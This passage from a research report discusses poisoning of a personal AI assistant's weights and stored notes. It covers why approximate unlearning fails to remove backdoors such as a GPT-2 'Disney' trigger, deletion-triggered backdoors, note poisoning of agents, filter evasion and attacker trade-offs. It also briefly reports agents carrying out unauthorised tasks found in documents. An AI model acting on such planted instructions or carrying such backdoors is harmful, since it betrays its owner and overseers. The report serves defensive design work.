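Approximate unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain items, using a small fraction of the computing power that retraining needs. The most thorough test on poisoned models is by Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method the full set of poisoned items, which a real defender would rarely have, and up to 10 percent of the computing power used in the original training.

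One attack simply made the image classifier less accurate. The results after unlearning were:

| Repair | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images of 50,000 | With 1,250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Move away from the old model's answers on the poison while keeping them elsewhere (SCRUB) | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
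| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reverse the gradient steps on the poison | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further clean training worked well against attacks that lowered overall accuracy, probably because training on ordinary images counteracts that kind of damage. It typically failed against attacks on particular images. Reversing the gradient steps weakened those targeted attacks, but always reduced accuracy by well over 10 percent. None of the methods tested removed the language model's backdoor, which the attacker had created by changing the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the trigger word, "Disney".

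Pawelczyk and colleagues also added random noise to some training inputs, which did no visible harm but left a trace in the model. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent recognised 2.8 percent of these inputs both before and after a repair by further training on clean data. A perfect repair would have reduced the figure to 1 percent. A standard privacy test suggested that most of the repair methods had worked, so it would have misled an operator who relied on it.

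Two mechanisms, both checked on much simpler models, may explain why clean training fails to repair a poisoned model. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary items does, so undoing the change takes more steps than the repair budget allows. The second is that poison moves the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so more clean training hardly affects the change. The second explanation matches the experiments in which planted behaviours outlasted thousands of clean updates.

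Later research has qualified this result without overturning it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* had found that selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the bad data, could remove a simple image backdoor when the defender knew only 10 percent of the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it failed on their attacks even with all the poison known, which they attribute to their attacks being more adversarial. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that each earlier method worked only in certain cases, depending on how much of the bad data the defender knew and how regular that data was. Their own method moves the bad data's influence into new neurons and then removes those neurons. It performed well across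 the range of cases, but they too worked with image classifiers.

*DUP* (2025) uses a language model's internal activations to find suspicious examples, then trains an adapter to remove the backdoor, and reports good results. *BackFlush* (2026) teaches the model a second, known behaviour and then removes it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Simply reversing the gradient steps damaged the model indiscriminately, so *BackFlush* uses a gentler method. These results are promising, but Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked on attacks from another. An operator would therefore have to test a repair against the attack actually found.

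A repair also has to survive the next update. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2025) found that training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one leading unlearning method had supposedly removed. Those abilities came from ordinary pre-training, so a planted habit might behave differently. Still, the example assistant trains on 300 new items on its first night back in service, so an operator who unlearned the habit instead of retraining would need to repeat the tests after every update for a while.

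Unlearning makes the most sense when retraining would take weeks and the operator has no usable old version of the model. For a personal adapter, unlearning saves a few hours of retraining.

### Keeping logs while deleting private data

Tracing and rebuilding require old data that the owner may want to delete. Suppose that on day 20 she deletes an email from day 5 about an illness. Copies remain in the logs and the replay data, and the email has influenced every version since night 5. To honour the deletion fully, the operator would have to delete or rebuild all those versions, including the one from night 7. If the operator deleted them, the newest clean version on day 31 would be the monthly one from night 0.

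As Bourtoule and colleagues explain, privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and unlearning research began with requests to do this. Approximate unlearning doesn't fully meet such requests. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that, even without poisoning, models recognised slightly altered copies of supposedly forgotten examples more often than retrained models did.

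A reasonable compromise is to encrypt each logged item with its own key, held on the owner's device, and to keep the text only for as long as the slowest plausible detection would take. When the owner deletes an item, the device destroys its key. The log keeps the sender, the date, the list of updates that used the item and a fingerprint that can only be computed with a secret key, since anyone could identify a short text from an ordinary fingerprint by guessing. The operator can then no longer read the item, which makes an investigation harder if the owner deleted a poisoned email as spam. But the operator can still see which versions of the model the email reached, and a rebuild can't train on the email again. Saved versions are harder to reconcile with deletion because they may already have learned from the deleted item. The operator could rebuild the weekly and monthly versions once a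 month without the deleted items, and tell the owner about the delay.

On a shared model, the attacker may be a user with the same right to deletion as other users, and could use it to remove evidence. Deletion can also be part of the attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays weak until the operator unlearns certain clean examples, after which its success rate climbs steadily. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poison that makes approximate unlearning so inaccurate that the operator has to retrain repeatedly. Every deletion that changes the weights should therefore go through the same release gate as a nightly update.

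## Deciding what to store in weights and what to keep as notes

If the example assistant had only stored and searched the stranger's 21 emails instead of training on them, the developer would not have needed a rollback. An assistant can remember a great deal through stored notes alone, so its poisoning risk depends on what the developer chooses to store in weights rather than notes.

### What training adds

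Engram's co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, want a model to know a company the way someone who has worked there for several years does. They told Sequoia Capital that much of this knowledge, such as a team's priorities, isn't in any one document that a search could find. Biderman says a trained model can answer some questions using 100 tokens, compared with 100,000 for a leading model. Engram sells this approach, so these claims need independent tests. The founders concede that notes remain valuable and that facts that change constantly are hard to store in weights.

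Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* proposes storing a person's preferences, skills and tool habits in an adapter, and keeping facts, past events and documents in external storage.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a mathematical argument for training on skills. Suppose a job involves k concepts, and the assistant must handle any two of them together. A model with fixed weights answers correctly when its notes contain that exact pair, and otherwise with accuracy a. To reach a target accuracy, it needs at least

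stored examples = (target − a) / (1 − a) × k(k − 1) / 2

With 100 concepts, a = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, that is about 3,700 of the 4,950 pairs. A trained model may need far fewer examples if the pairs follow a simple rule. But if the fixed model already gets 90 percent of new pairs right using its notes, the argument is no reason to train. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the two approaches on leading models using equal amounts of compute.

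There is little direct evidence on personal data. *CRMA* (2026) reports a pilot with 150 comparisons on three collections of personal notes. In the pilot, a fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion weights was better at drawing inferences across notes than a stronger model that searched them.

Single facts, such as a supplier's account number, are better kept as notes. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-weight model 20 invented facts, one update at a time. Afterwards it correctly answered 46 percent of questions about the earlier facts if each update had used 24 varied examples, and 1 percent if each had repeated a single statement. The original model scored 91 percent with the fact in its context, though under more lenient marking. Even with varied examples, the updates cut the model's average on a set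 of general tests from 81 to 62 percent. Adapters also struggle to reproduce a text exactly, according to *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026).

### Gwern's guardian angels

The writer Gwern Branwen goes furthest in arguing for storing information in weights. *Guardian Angels* (2025) proposes training a model to imitate one person's personality, values and preferences, so it can work on that person's behalf and screen their messages for scams. Gwern argues that no context window can hold a lifetime of reading and correspondence, and that search fails when nobody knows what to search for. Frozen models also never learn from corrections, so time spent correcting them is wasted.

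The security argument is that a general-purpose assistant will follow almost any instruction in its context, because almost any instruction could be legitimate for some user. A model trained to be one particular person would have no reason to send that person's passwords to a stranger, and would treat a hostile message as that person treats a phishing email. Gwern introduces this claim with "I speculate" and rates confidence in the essay as "possible".

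The evidence is mixed. In the CLaaS experiment, training on conversations with an attacker made a model much better at keeping its rules. But in the OpenClaw-RL experiment, training on an owner's honest thanks made agents carry out more unauthorised tasks they found in documents. A developer can also train a model before release to resist injections, without using anyone's private mail. The strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3 percent of the time against the model in *SecPO* (2026), compared with 94.0 percent against an earlier defended model.

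*Guardian Angels* proposes training a model on the user's emails, chat logs and saved web pages, but never mentions poisoning. The secure servers it discusses at length don't protect against hostile text that arrives as ordinary mail. Training a model to predict the text of a phishing email also makes it more likely to write one, whereas reading such an email doesn't normally have that effect on a person.

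The developer could keep much of what Gwern wants by calculating the loss only on the owner's words, with incoming mail as context. The model would then learn how she answers strangers without learning to write their messages. This is inferred from how training works, not from any experiment. An attacker could still influence her replies, which the model trains on. Gwern's design also includes a permanent log, from which the operator can retrain the model after an attack.

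Gwern estimates that a model that keeps updating its weights costs more than three times as much to run as a frozen one, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Engram's savings come later, whenever the model answers without rereading its sources. By Gwern's ratio, training once on an email saves computation only if the assistant would otherwise have reread it more than three times. If the developer trained on 24 varied examples about as long as the email, as O'Neill and colleagues did, the break-even point would be 72 readings.

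### Notes that an owner can read and delete

An owner can open a note, see that it is wrong and delete it, which nobody can do with weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which nobody could locate in the weights, and says that most deployed agents use inspectable stores for such reasons. In a good store, according to Stanford HAI's workshop report *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), each entry would have a date, a source and a confidence level, and a permanent log would record every change. The store would also separate what the user said from what a model inferred, so that the user could correct the inferences.

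Google's Gemini app uses this approach on a large scale. It can search a user's Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services if the user connects them (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). One person's data can be orders of magnitude larger than the model's million-token context, so software selects and condenses what each request needs. The example assistant would face the same limit, because at 300 items a day and 300 tokens each, a million tokens would hold only 11 days of items.

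Data kept in context can still end up in training. Google says it doesn't train directly on the Gmail inbox or Photos library, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped produce them. A sentence from a stranger's email could therefore enter training as an excerpt. User corrections can also fail. Venkatachary admits that a user who says she doesn't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

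### Attacks on stored notes

Attackers can also poison notes, often with a single message. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, put hostile text into the files, web pages and messages that two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, read during ordinary tasks. The text entered OpenClaw's notes in 34 percent of cases and Hermes's in 67 percent. About 5 percent of all attacks on OpenClaw and 43 percent of those on Hermes also changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes writes notes more freely and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its notes only when it decides to.

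Filters built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. A false statement of company policy, for example, contains no instruction for them to detect. The best filter caught 84 percent of attacks with explicit commands or obvious repetition, but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through later tasks in five note systems. With attack text tuned to each system, the poisoned result changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 30 to 71 percent of runs. The effect weakened over time in four of the systems, but in the fifth, Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in context, the agent still did what the attacker wanted in about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

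Harmless material protected notes against poisoning, as it does weights. When Yang and colleagues filled the notes with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, the attack affected at most 5 percent of later tasks, and none in Letta. But in one system, the attack still affected at least one later task in 45 percent of runs.

Deleting the original note may not be enough, because agents also wrote new notes about what they had done under the attacker's influence, and these could contain the instruction too. Depending on the system, 1 to 18 percent of the sessions that retrieved the tuned poison found it only in these later copies. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) studies automatic repair of poisoned notes, but assumes that only a small fraction of notes are malicious.

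| | Notes | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dose | One message can be enough | About 10 examples to favour a product, hundreds for a harmful command |
| Visibility | Anyone with access can read the text, but it may look plausible | No readable text, so testers have to provoke the behaviour |
| Duration | Until someone deletes it, though other notes may crowd it out | Varies widely: in tests by Zhan and colleagues, 7 to 20% of ordinary backdoor attacks still worked after long clean training |
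| Removal | Minutes, if the owner finds every copy | Hours of retraining from a clean version, if one exists |

Notes are thus easier to poison, but weights are harder to inspect and repair. The experiments behind the table used different models and goals, so we can't tell from it which kind of memory is safer overall, and Xu and colleagues also decline to rank them. A fact can also leave a trace in the weights after it disappears from a model's answers. In O'Neill and colleagues' model, the typical fact that the model could no longer give in any answer kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. An owner can check that a note is gone, but can't conclude from a harmless answer that a false account number has left the weights.

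If an assistant has both kinds of memory, a poisoned note can also affect its weights. When the note shapes an answer and the nightly update trains on that answer, deleting the note no longer removes its effect.

### Why an attacker might choose the slower route

An attacker who wants a password today has little reason to poison an adapter. Poisoning takes repeated messages and at least one night of training, and the attacker may never see the result, while prompt injection takes one email and the attacker quickly learns whether it worked. Most attackers will probably choose injection, so a developer with limited time should defend against it first.

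Poisoning suits an attacker who can't predict when the assistant will make the decision he wants to influence. Suppose a hotel wants an assistant to recommend it, and the assistant's owner plans four trips a year. An injection works only if its text is in the context on one of the four days when the owner plans a trip. If the hotel got an injection into the context all four times, and each had a 13 percent chance of working, it would influence about half a trip a year. A planted preference that worked 39 percent of the time, PoisonForge's average with ten examples, would influence about 1.6 trips a year if it didn't fade. These rates come from unrelated experiments, but the calculation shows why better defences against injection could make poisoning more attractive.

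Filters that examine text when the assistant reads it also miss a weight change. By the time the owner asks about hotels, the hostile emails may be months old and no longer in the context, so the filter has nothing to flag. The emails only had to pass any filter on the training data.

With a single message, an attacker can poison an assistant's notes and gain much of the same advantage as from poisoning its weights, but the notes' text has to return to the context, where a filter could still catch it. If the notes are unguarded, an attacker would probably try them before the weights. Poisoning the weights makes more sense when the notes are well guarded, or when the assistant trains on mail that it never turns into notes.

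### A rule for each kind of data

A developer should first ask whether a note would be enough, and then who could have written the data. In the table, known contacts include colleagues, and the waiting period and caps come from the trust tiers used for screening.

| Data | Notes | Personal adapter | Shared model | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that change or must be exact | Yes, with their source | No | No | Evidence that models recall facts better from context |
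| The owner's own writing and corrections | Yes, immediately | Yes, weekly | Only with permission and a cap per account | Judgement that habits are worth training |
| Known contacts | Yes, with the sender's name | Colleagues with a cap, others after 14 days | No | Judgement about whom to trust |
| Strangers | Searchable, but never saved as instructions | No | No | Evidence that small doses can work, though not yet from a real inbox |
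| Open web | The same | No | Only saved copies that have passed screening | Evidence that outsiders can alter pages, judgement about the exception |

The rule is stricter for a shared model because its users are strangers to one another, and diluting poisoned examples with clean data offers little protection when their number matters more than their share of the data. Training a shared model on private mail would also improve it too little to justify the risk to the mail owner's privacy.

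Updating weekly is also a judgement, but it lets the assistant's 14 saved versions cover 91 days, compared with 13 if it trained daily. The owner loses little by waiting, because a note can apply her correction immediately and the next update can train on it. A shared model can update more often if its operator has staff to review each release.

The developer can test whether the adapter is worth having. Xu and colleagues propose comparing a system that searches past cases, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains its weights, and one that combines these methods, all with the same data and computing budget. For the example assistant, the developer could spend a month running a second copy that uses only notes, and have the owner rate both copies' answers without knowing which is which. If she can't tell them apart, the developer should not update the weights.
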